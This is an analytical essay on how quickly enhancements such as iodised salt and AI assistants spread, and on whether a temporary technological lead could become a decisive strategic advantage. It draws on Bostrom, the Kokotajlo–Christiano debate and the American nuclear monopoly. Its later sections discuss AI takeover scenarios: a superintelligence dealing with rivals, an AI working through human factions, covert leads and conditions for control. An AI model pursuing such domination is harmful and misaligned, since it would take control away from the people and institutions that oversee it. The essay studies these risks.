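The body uses iodine to make the thyroid hormones that a baby's brain needs to develop normally in the womb. Where soil and water contain little iodine, a mother's diet may not supply enough. Adding a small amount to table salt solves the problem. In 1924 the Morton Salt Company began selling iodised salt throughout the United States, and by 1930 its iodised salt was reportedly outselling its plain salt about eight to one.

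*The Cognitive Effects of Micronutrient Deficiency* (Feyrer, Politi and Weil, 2017) used natural differences in iodine between places to estimate its effect on intelligence. First World War recruitment records showed where goitre, a swelling of the thyroid gland that iodine deficiency can cause, had been common. Second World War records covered men born before and after 1924. The army tended to send recruits with higher test scores to the Air Forces, so the share of men who went there indirectly measured ability.

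Schools and incomes were also changing in the 1920s, so simply comparing older and younger men would have been misleading. Feyrer and colleagues tested whether the younger men had gained more in places that used to lack iodine than elsewhere. For example, if the share sent to the Air Forces had risen by six percentage points in those places and by four elsewhere, they would have attributed the two-point difference to iodine.

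Iodised salt raised IQ by an estimated 15 points, or about one standard deviation, in the most deficient quarter of the population. If nobody else gained, the national average rose by just under four points. The exact gain in that quarter is uncertain because the estimate depends on how test scores affected military assignments. But even half that gain would exceed the roughly five points that embryo selection companies' figures imply for choosing among five embryos.

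A later study, *When It Rains It Pours* by Adhvaryu, Bednar and colleagues, compared people who were in the womb after iodised salt became available with slightly older people, in states with more and less iodine deficiency. It found that the extra iodine also raised income by 11%, mostly because of better economic outcomes for young women.

Iodized salt spread unusually quickly for an enhancement, for several reasons. It needed very little iodine, so adding it cost almost nothing. Families already bought salt every few months, and the new kind came from the same factories and shops. Nobody needed a prescription, an operation or training to use it.

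Iodized salt also narrowed differences in ability, because it corrected a deficiency. People who already got enough iodine gained nothing, and a rich family could not make its children more intelligent by buying more. There was no stronger version for early users to switch to, so families who got the salt later could catch up completely, at least in the children born afterwards.

Iodised salt did not help everyone at once, because adults could not regain the intelligence they had lost to iodine deficiency before birth, and the first children to benefit did not start work until the 1940s. It also harmed some older people, because a thyroid gland that has adapted to too little iodine can become dangerously overactive when the supply rises. Feyrer and colleagues found a large increase in deaths from thyroid disease after 1924. A long safety trial might have detected this risk, but it would have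 delayed the benefit to children.

Iodized salt did not reach the whole world quickly. In 2017, more than ninety years after Morton's launch, Feyrer and colleagues still described iodine deficiency as the leading cause of preventable intellectual disability. An enhancement that is almost free and spreads through one country within a decade can still fail to reach many of the people who would gain most.

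### The spread of AI assistants

Iodine reached people through salt, which they were already buying. AI assistants have a similar advantage because people can use them on phones and computers they already own, while data centres do most of the computing.

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. According to Fink and colleagues, the United States accounted for more than 70% of its traffic at launch, about 25% a month later, and roughly 20% after that. By mid-2023, ChatGPT had about 500 million unique users a month, though such counts can be too high because someone with a phone and a laptop may be counted twice. OpenAI reported 100 million weekly users in November 2023 and 800 million in October 2025, or about one person in ten worldwide.

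Personal computers took 11 years from their market launch to reach a tenth of American households, and the internet took six. ChatGPT reached a similar share of the world's population in about three years, but it had the advantage that computers and the internet had already spread.

Early use was spread less evenly between countries than it sounds. Americans make up about 4% of the world's population, so a 20% share of traffic means the average American produced more than five times as much as the average person elsewhere. Use also varies within countries. In a Pew Research Center survey in early 2025, 58% of American adults under 30 had ever used ChatGPT, compared with 10% of those aged 65 or over. People with more education were also much more likely to have tried it.

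Estimates of how many companies use AI depend on the wording of the survey question. The US Census Bureau originally asked firms whether they had used AI in the past two weeks to produce goods or services. About 4% said yes in September 2023 and about 9% in mid-2025. Later in 2025, the bureau began asking about use in any business function, and the share was nearly twice as high. A bakery whose manager writes advertisements with a chatbot might well answer no to the old question and yes to the new one. Under either question, a yes from that bakery would count the same as a yes from a firm that has redesigned all its work around AI.

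Prices for AI models have fallen far faster than for any drug or implant. The price of models at the level of GPT-3.5 fell 500-fold in less than three years, which means it halved about every four months. At that rate, if a new ability first cost 100 times what most people can pay, they could afford it in a little over two years, instead of the almost seven in the earlier example of a price that halves every year.

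Those two years are an estimate of L for a fixed level of ability, and they apply only if the developer offers the model to the public. The newest models may cost as much at launch as the last generation did, or more. People with a fixed budget can therefore get much better AI each year and still be about two years behind anyone who pays for the best.

### Access and effective use

As More's example of office computers suggested, people can have a technology without benefiting from it. Fink and colleagues point out that users often need new skills and that firms may have to invent new ways of doing business. A count of users doesn't show whether these changes have happened.

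Electric power in factories is the classic example of a delayed benefit. Public power stations opened in the early 1880s, but American manufacturing did not see large productivity gains until the 1920s, as the economic historian Paul David described in 1990. A steam-powered factory had one big engine that drove every machine through shafts and belts. At first, many owners replaced the engine with a large electric motor and kept everything else. The larger gains came after factories gave each machine its own motor, because managers could then arrange the machines in the order of the work.

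Such a delay can hide a lead or create one. Suppose two firms with 100 workers each start using the same AI system on the same day. The first assigns five workers to redesign its procedures for two years, while the second uses the system only to write letters. During that time, the first firm looks about 5% less productive. If the redesign then raises its output by 30%, it is far ahead, although both firms have had the technology equally long. The second firm still needs two years to reorganise, so L for the useful version is two years instead of zero.

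Evidence is mixed on whether AI narrows differences in individual skill. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied about 5,000 customer-support workers who received suggestions from an AI assistant. The workers solved about 15% more problems per hour on average. New and less skilled workers gained the most and the best workers gained little, so the gap between them narrowed. But in an experiment with small-business owners in Kenya, an AI adviser helped owners whose businesses were already doing well, while those who were struggling did worse with it.

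The results may differ because the two tasks were different. The support system suggested answers based partly on what the best workers had written, so beginners could copy good practice. The business owners had to decide what to ask and which advice to follow. If so, AI narrows gaps between people when it supplies the judgement but widens them when users have to rely on their own.

AI researchers also expect a long delay between machines being able to do work and the economy using them for it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) discusses a 2023 survey in which the median forecast for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047. The median for the full automation of labour, which also requires businesses to put the machines to work, was 2116, 69 years later. A year earlier, the difference had been 104 years, and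 a change of 35 years in such a short time shows that the estimate is not very precise. The wording of the questions also affects the answers, but few of the researchers seem to think that deployment follows automatically from ability.

### Waiting times compared with rates of improvement

Woo and Magee's data can be used to calculate the ratio L/T for real products. In the table, L is the time it took for ownership of the product to rise from 10% to 50% of American households. T is the time it took for the product's underlying technology to double in performance, at its long-run average rate. The last column is g^(L/T) with g = 2, the factor by which the technology improved during L.

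| Product | Wait from 10% to 50% of households (L) | Time for performance to double (T) | Doublings during the wait (L/T) | Improvement during the wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washing machine | 35 years | 24 years | 1.5 | 2.8-fold |
| Refrigerator | 11 years | 24 years | 0.5 | 1.4-fold |
| Car | 11 years | 9.7 years | 1.1 | 2.2-fold |
| Mobile phone | 7 years | 2.7 years | 2.6 | 6-fold |
| Internet | 6 years | 1.9 years | 3.1 | 9-fold |
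| Personal computer | 14 years | 1.9 years | 7.3 | About 160-fold |

The phone and the internet spread faster than the older products, as Sandberg's example of Swedish mobile phones would suggest. But the pace of improvement in the technology behind them increased by an even larger factor, so L/T rose. More generations of the technology passed before most people had it, even though they waited fewer years.

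These ratios exaggerate the lead that people had. A chip with 160 times as many transistors does not make its owner 160 times as productive. The formula also does not account for late adopters skipping to the newest version. A household that bought its first computer in 1999 got a 1999 model, so its disadvantage in equipment ended with the purchase.

When a company updates an online service such as an AI assistant, everyone on the same plan can get the new version at about the same time, so L for each new version is close to zero for existing users. L may still be many years for someone who has never used an assistant.

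## Whether a temporary lead can become decisive

A lead that others would normally close in a few years can still matter a great deal if its holder uses the time to stop them from catching up. The simple model of the lead leaves this out because it assumes that the first users' actions don't affect the adoption lag L.

The extreme case is a decisive strategic advantage, which Bostrom defines as enough for "complete world domination" (quoted in *Decisive Strategic Advantage without a Hard Takeoff (part 1)*, 2016). A group with this advantage could choose not to use it, or could use it to create what Bostrom calls a singleton, a single decision-making body strong enough to solve all the world's major coordination problems.

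### Past races and the length of a takeoff

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom asked whether one AI project could get far enough ahead to dictate the future. He began with earlier races for strategic technologies. In his examples, the leading project was a few months to a few years ahead of the next, according to *Superintelligence 7*, Katja Grace's 2014 summary for an online reading group. Four races between the United States and the Soviet Union show the range.

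| Achievement | First | Second | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb | United States, July 1945 | Soviet Union, August 1949 | 49 months |
| Hydrogen bomb | United States, November 1952 | Soviet Union, August 1953 | 9 months |
| Satellite | Soviet Union, October 1957 | United States, January 1958 | 4 months |
| Person in space | Soviet Union, April 1961 | United States, May 1961 | 3 weeks |

The length of these gaps depends on what counts as the same achievement. The Soviet bomb of 1953 had a less powerful design than the American one, and the Soviet Union did not test a comparable design until November 1955, three years after the Americans. The first American in space flew for only fifteen minutes, and no American orbited the Earth until ten months after Yuri Gagarin did.

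Bostrom compared gaps of this size with how long a takeoff might last. If AI went from roughly human ability to far beyond it in days or weeks, a project three months ahead would finish before its nearest rival had started. If the transition took decades, many projects would be under way at once and probably none would get far ahead. If it took months or a few years, either outcome would be possible. A 2020 blog summary of *Superintelligence* says a lead becomes dangerous once it reaches months, because the first strong superintelligence might then have enough time to deal with its potential rivals.

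If progress accelerates, one AI can end up far ahead of another even when their takeoffs overlap. Suppose an AI's ability doubles after eight weeks, then after four more, then two, then one. A rival on the same path but four weeks behind trails by one doubling at week 8 and by three at week 15. Forethought's 2026 paper on intelligence explosions warns that AI systems improving their successors would widen a lead of a few months in this way, making a winner-take-all outcome more likely.

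AI Impacts is more doubtful in *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*. It says a decisive advantage arguably requires a large discontinuity, meaning a single advance worth many years of earlier progress. It had confirmed only about five advances worth more than ten years. It also rejected the idea that copying would create a sudden jump. For example, anyone can copy a new audio player onto millions of computers at once, but it replaces players that were only slightly worse.

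Their evidence concerns jumps in the best technology available anywhere. A gap between two groups can also grow without a jump, if one keeps its improvements from the other.

Bostrom also thought a superintelligent AI would be more likely to use its lead than a group of people would, because people tend to avoid large gambles and members of a government or company disagree with one another. One participant in Grace's reading group imagined a plan with a 50% chance of world control and a 50% chance of destruction. The American government would probably have rejected it, but an AI that cared only about the expected total of some quantity across the universe might accept it.

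### Kokotajlo's case for a decisive lead in a soft takeoff

In 2019 the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argued that a leader might not need a hard takeoff. He accepted a prediction by Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, that the transition would resemble the Industrial Revolution but run 10 to 100 times as fast. His argument had four steps:

1. Since the Industrial Revolution, the strongest country has several times been able to defeat the whole world as it was thirty years earlier.
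2. If progress is 10 to 100 times as fast, a lead of between three years and 0.3 years covers as much progress as thirty years did then.
3. Leads of that length are common in technology, and a project might keep one for several years.
4. Therefore one project could gain a decisive advantage even while the rest of the world advances quickly.

He put the chance of such an advantage at 30% or more, given a soft takeoff. To support the first step, he noted that the best naval ships of 1850 were obsolete by 1860, and he thought the Germany of 1939 would probably have beaten the entire world of 1910.

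Kokotajlo showed that the third step does not require a project that innovates faster than everyone else combined. Suppose the rest of the world publishes 1,000 useful ideas a year, while the leading project discovers 20 and its closest rival discovers 15, and both keep theirs secret. Everyone can use the 1,000, so the leader ends the year five ideas further ahead of its rival, although it produced only about 2% of the total.

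He expected leaks and spying to increase much less than the pace of research, because the people and institutions involved would be much the same. A secret that a company can keep for a year is worth more if that year brings ten times as much progress. Soviet spies penetrated the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs, but the Soviet Union still took four years longer to build its own.

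### Objections about trade and size

Christiano replied that a project could not rely on public ideas alone, because firms also pay to use one another's private inventions. A firm that sells nothing has less money for those inventions and for computers and energy, which he thought mattered more to AI progress than rare insights.

Suppose two companies start with annual budgets of $10 billion. One keeps its AI secret and raises the same $10 billion from investors each year. The other sells its AI and doubles its budget every year, so after three years it has $80 billion a year to spend. The secretive company would then need ideas good enough to make up for an eightfold difference in resources. In a slow economy, investors can cover such a difference for years, as they have for many AI companies, but if the economy doubled every year, those investors would soon be relatively poor.

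Kokotajlo conceded much of this but suggested that a government could avoid the problem by taxing the fast-growing economy and giving the money to a project that kept everything secret. Christiano agreed that a major power might eventually get far enough ahead to win a war easily, but he doubted that a company could.

The thirty-year comparison is between whole countries and the world, and a single project would start much smaller. Another commenter pointed out that a country with an eighth of the world's resources needs to double them only three times to match the total, while a project that spends a billion dollars a year, roughly a hundred-thousandth of world spending, needs about seventeen doublings. In his contribution to Grace's reading group, Christiano had estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would have to become roughly 10,000 times as productive to outcompete everyone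 else. Even that increase would have given it only about an eighth of world output at the time.

The first step also has a practical weakness. The Germany of 1939 depended on trade, fuel and factories that did not exist in 1910, so one commenter expected its tanks to run out of petrol before they conquered western Europe.

### Time and ideas as measures of the lead

Kokotajlo later decided that his third step contained a serious mistake, which none of the commenters had noticed. He had treated a lead measured in secret ideas as if it were measured in years.

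Suppose a field produces 100 ideas a year and the leader has 300 that nobody else knows, so it is three years ahead. If everyone then speeds up tenfold, the others can find 300 ideas in less than four months, and the lead shrinks to that. To stay three years ahead, the leader would have to build up 3,000 secret ideas.

The same arithmetic applies to his second step. A thirty-year lead at the old pace and a three-year lead at the new pace both amount to 3,000 ideas. If the number of secret ideas determines who would win, faster progress alone does not reduce the number needed for a decisive lead. A leader that kept a tenth of the field's new ideas to itself would add 100 a year at the faster pace. Even if nothing leaked, it would take 27 years to get from 300 to 3,000, and a soft takeoff might well be over by then.

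Kokotajlo still thought that a company doing 30% of the relevant research at the start of a takeoff would probably get a decisive advantage. In this example, the company would need nine years if its share stayed constant. His view is more convincing if the early lead compounds and the share rises, for instance because the company's secret AI does research that its rivals cannot match.

### Why the American nuclear monopoly did not last

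Sandberg had set out tests for a decisive lead in his 1998 essay. He called a technology dominant if it gives its first owner practically unlimited power over everyone else, and thought it would have to meet four conditions:

- No other technology can stop it, and neither can simple responses such as hiding or infiltration.
- The owner can detect anyone who is developing the same technology or a competing one.
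- The owner is far enough ahead to prevent that development.
- The owner is clearly willing to use it to dominate, even if desperate opponents might strike back irrationally.

The American lead in atomic bombs looked as if it could become decisive. The United States first tested one on 16 July 1945 and the Soviet Union on 29 August 1949, so the monopoly lasted four years and six weeks. The stockpile figures below were secret at the time.

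| Year | American bombs | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | The war ends after attacks on Hiroshima and Nagasaki |
| 1946 | 9 | The Soviet Union opposes an American plan for international control |
| 1947 | 13 | A civilian commission takes over the American weapons programme |
| 1948 | 50 | The Soviet Union blockades West Berlin |
| 1949 | About 170 | The Soviet Union tests its own bomb |

The Soviet Union was about four years behind the United States throughout the American monopoly on atomic bombs, but the number of American bombs rose 85-fold in that time. For most of the monopoly, the United States had very little means of using its technical lead. A team of about 40 people needed two days to assemble each bomb, and until 1948 only about 30 aircraft could carry one.

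Early atomic bombs therefore fell short of Sandberg's first condition. A participant in Grace's discussion noted that the Soviet Union had recovered from losing a large part of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942. He expected that it would have responded to the loss of a few cities by overrunning the rest of Europe. In May 1949, an American military committee similarly estimated that atomic attacks on 70 Soviet cities would kill up to 2.7 million people and destroy 30% to 40% of industrial capacity, but would not by themselves make the country surrender.

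American intelligence did not meet the second condition either. Stalin had a bomb programme by early 1943, more than two years before the first American test, according to the Stimson Center's *80 Years with the Bomb*. In July 1949 the CIA still considered mid-1953 the most likely date for a Soviet bomb. The Soviets tested one the next month, and the Americans learned of it from radioactive dust that one of their aircraft collected several days later.

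Preventing a Soviet bomb would have required either inspectors inside the Soviet Union or a war. Secretary of War Henry Stimson and some of the scientists favoured international control. The American plan of 1946 would have put nuclear technology under an international authority, but the Soviet Union rejected it because it expected other countries to outvote it. Reports of Soviet espionage in late 1945 and early 1946 also made it harder for President Truman to argue for sharing control.

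A temporary lead can become decisive only if whoever holds it is also willing to use it. Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover* describes serious discussion of building up the US arsenal, then threatening the Soviet Union, and launching a nuclear first strike if the threats failed. The mathematician John von Neumann, who had worked on the bomb, supported a preventive war because he was confident that Soviet spies had already obtained much of the design.

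According to an essay from the Council on Foreign Relations, the American government chose to help its allies rebuild their economies and defend themselves instead of exploiting its strength. It also cut its armed forces from about 12 million people in 1945 to about 1.5 million in 1947, far too few to occupy the Soviet Union.

A contributor to *the abruptness of nuclear weapons* thought the United States probably had a decisive advantage and could have prevented a Soviet bomb, but "didn't push it". This is more plausible for 1949, when the arsenal was growing fast, than for 1946. Even in 1949, preventing a Soviet bomb would have meant killing millions of people with no assurance of victory, and a democratic government that had just fought a world war was unlikely to choose that.

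One monopoly can't show what would happen with another technology. Ord (2022) points out that competing companies, rather than national programmes, may develop advanced AI, and that the world is not on the brink of total war. Some of these differences make a deliberate bid for control less likely. But unlike an atomic bomb, an AI could add to its own lead by helping to design better successors.

### When it pays to keep an enhancement

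A leader that sells its technology usually gives up the chance of a decisive advantage. *Most Technologies Aren't Races* observes that Thomas Edison may have won the electricity race and got rich, but neither his descendants nor his country gained lasting power over others. All developed countries now have electricity. Cotton-Barratt and Ord expect that if AI takes off slowly, its developers will probably license copies and competitors will have time to catch up, which would keep the balance of power closer to what it is now.

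A company that invents an enhancement has reason to sell it, mostly because selling earns more than keeping it exclusive. Suppose a company with 1,000 employees invents an enhancement that makes people 50% more productive. If each employee's work is worth $200,000 a year, keeping the enhancement to itself adds $100 million a year. Selling it to a million people for $5,000 a year each brings in $5 billion a year. Even if rivals' access cancels the company's whole gain in productivity, the company is far better off selling.

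An owner that can expand into its customers' business may earn more by doing so than by selling to them. A company cannot easily hire a million people to use its drug, but an AI developer with enough chips can run a million copies of its own system. The developer might then earn more by designing medicines itself than by renting the system to drug companies.

A state may also have a military reason to keep an enhancement rather than sell it. If a better cipher-breaker gives one army an advantage, selling it to the opposing army removes that advantage, and no likely price would make up for the loss. Armed forces therefore keep secrets that a business would sell. For decades, Britain tried to protect a whole industry by banning the export of textile machinery and the emigration of skilled workers, but spies and entrepreneurs took the designs and skills abroad. A single AI laboratory employs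 far fewer people who might leak its methods than an entire industry does.

Wei Dai, replying to Kokotajlo, suggested that an AI company need not choose between the two. It could sell access to its AI as an online service, keep the program on its own computers, and forbid customers to use it for AI research. The public would get much of the benefit without learning how to make the next version. A measure of L based on users would then be close to zero, even though no rival could build an equally good system for a year or more.

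Grace doubted that the choice would involve much strategy. She thought that one option would probably be obviously better in the circumstances, but that it is hard to predict which. Someone who invented writing on their own might have expected it to bring great power, but would have gained little by keeping it to themselves, because writing is useful mainly when other people can read.

### Open and restricted AI models in 2026

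AI developers were doing some of each by 2026. In May, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models trailed the most capable models by about four months. Open-weight models have published trained parameters, so anyone with suitable hardware can run them without the developer's permission.

A four-month lead is short compared with the 49 months between the first American and first Soviet atomic bombs. By Kokotajlo's original calculation, it would be equivalent to a thirty-year lead during the Industrial Revolution only if progress were 90 times as fast as it was then. The four-month estimate is therefore good evidence that ordinary commercial competition had not yet given any developer a decisive lead in general ability. It also means a developer with a dangerous new model cannot count on years of exclusive control.

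But a comparison of published models can leave out the time a laboratory has already spent using its own model. If staff have a model for three months before its release and an open-weight equivalent appears four months after it, users of open models are seven months behind the laboratory. Staff may also have more computing power than any customer can buy. Laboratories have used some internal models to write code for their research, so early access could help staff improve the next version.

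Some developers also let only selected users use their models' strongest cyber functions. Most people might have the same model as a security company but be refused when they asked it to find a way into a computer network. Measuring the general lag would not reveal this gap, and nobody outside the developer could say when it would end.

There are serious safety reasons for limits of this kind. An AI with an expert virologist's knowledge could help a small group create a new pathogen, and one with advanced hacking skills could help attackers shut down a power grid. Defence takes longer than attack in both cases, because a hospital or electricity company may need months to install a fix after someone finds a weakness. If trusted defenders get the abilities first, they can repair their systems before attackers get them too. Publishing a model's weights removes that option, because the developer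 cannot recall a file that people have already copied.

The same limits concentrate power with the developer and whoever it selects. A tool that finds weaknesses to repair them can also find them in a rival's network. The people who write the rules usually keep unrestricted access. A government that chose the users could favour its own agencies or supporters.

These concerns can be met with different limits for different abilities. A developer could withhold instructions for attacking power grids and still let everyone use the model for medicine, education or ordinary programming. It could also give independent inspectors access to its safety work and plans without publishing the weights. A limit that is reviewed after a set period, such as six months, gives defenders a head start on repairs without automatically becoming permanent. Reserving the best system for AI research indefinitely is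 much harder to justify, because the owner could use it to increase the lead that made the restriction seem necessary.

### Could someone build a lead in secret?

If rivals do not know about a lead, they have no reason to hurry, copy it or unite against its holder. *outcomes of the geopolitical singularity* describes a scenario in which a country with nuclear weapons secretly develops superintelligence first and uses its advantage to dominate the rest.

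The Manhattan Project employed more than 100,000 people, yet most of the public knew nothing about it until the attack on Hiroshima. But the Soviet government, whose knowledge mattered more, had spies inside the project. A project can be secret from voters and legislators but known to its main rival, in which case secrecy prevents public control while providing little strategic surprise.

Grace's summary of Bostrom suggests that governments could easily watch very large projects but would struggle to trace small ones that had planned for secrecy from the start. Governments might also fail to see what a visible project was about to achieve, especially if companies and academics resisted the idea that their research was dangerous.

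How easy a lead is to hide also depends on the materials and equipment it requires. *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* points out that nuclear weapons need enriched uranium or plutonium and biological weapons need a laboratory, while a cyberweapon needs only a computer. A new drug for a hundred people would be easy to conceal. A frontier AI model is harder to hide because training it takes a large data centre, but outsiders who can see the data centre cannot tell from its electricity use whether the latest training run failed or produced a breakthrough.

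Theft can erode a lead protected by secrecy, though not always quickly. One participant in Grace's reading group noted that a country that breaks out of a shared nuclear programme must still build reactors and obtain material, while someone leaving a shared AI project might need only a few memory sticks. But a thief also needs suitable hardware and people who understand the system. If the stolen model takes three months to get running and the owner releases a better one internally every two months, the thief will still be behind when the stolen model starts working.

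A secret lead could also arise within the organisation that has the technology, leaving the rest of its staff as unprepared as everyone else. *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* asks how long someone would need to control a superintelligence to gain a decisive advantage, and whether a few hours would be enough for a rogue employee, or a few days for a military coup. Publishing the organisation's total computing power would not help much, but records of who gave the AI instructions might, if someone outside the group in charge kept them.

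### From a lead to lasting control

Small groups have sometimes conquered much larger ones. Hernán Cortés and Francisco Pizarro each arrived in the Americas with a few hundred Spaniards and helped bring down an empire of millions. Because this happened twice, it is harder to dismiss as luck. But both men also benefited from epidemics and from the many local people who wanted to overthrow their rulers. Kokotajlo argued that an AI could similarly work through human factions, perhaps by advising one side in a war. Counting only the people and money of whoever holds the lead would then understate their power.

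Winning a war is also different from keeping control afterwards. Situational Awareness' *the free world must prevail* uses the 1991 Gulf War as an example of how decisive a military lead of 20 to 30 years can be. The American-led coalition quickly drove the Iraqi army out of Kuwait, but it left the Iraqi government in power. The United States also invaded Afghanistan, whose serious weapons mostly dated from a war that ended in 1989, and still failed to achieve its political aims. Its opponents there could hide, wait and recruit, a possibility that Sandberg's first condition covers.

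A leader must also be free to act. A company with a very productive AI still depends on chip factories, power stations and the country where its computers are. Christiano thought that such a firm was more likely to have its assets seized than to take everyone else's. A company's lead may therefore become the government's, which could back it with an army, a police force and the power to ban competitors.

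A lead can also become decisive only if those who hold it act as one group. Grace points out that a type of AI could collectively outperform humanity without giving anyone a decisive advantage, because competing customers might control its copies. Enhanced people might not act together either, since they would have their own careers, loyalties and quarrels. The table compares a small group of enhanced people with an AI developer, assuming each has a large lead in ability.

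| Condition for control | A few hundred enhanced people | An AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| Enough capacity to act on a large scale | Unlikely, since each person can do only one job at a time | Possible if it has the chips and electricity to run millions of copies |
| Independence from outsiders | Low | Low at first, but higher if robots and factories come under its control |
| Ability to find and stop rivals | No better than other people's, unless they run a government | Possible through hacking and surveillance |
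| Unity | Doubtful over a whole career | Possible if a few people, or the AI itself, direct all the copies |
| Willingness to dominate | Varies from person to person | Depends on the people in charge and on the AI's goals |

Even a ten-year lead would probably bring enhanced people wealth and influence rather than control, unless they already held power in a major state. An AI developer might gain control with a much shorter lead, but only if it could run its system on a large scale, keep its suppliers and government from interfering, and stop rivals before they caught up. A few months would be very little time to do all of that with today's factories and institutions, but it could be enough if AI already did much of the work of running them.
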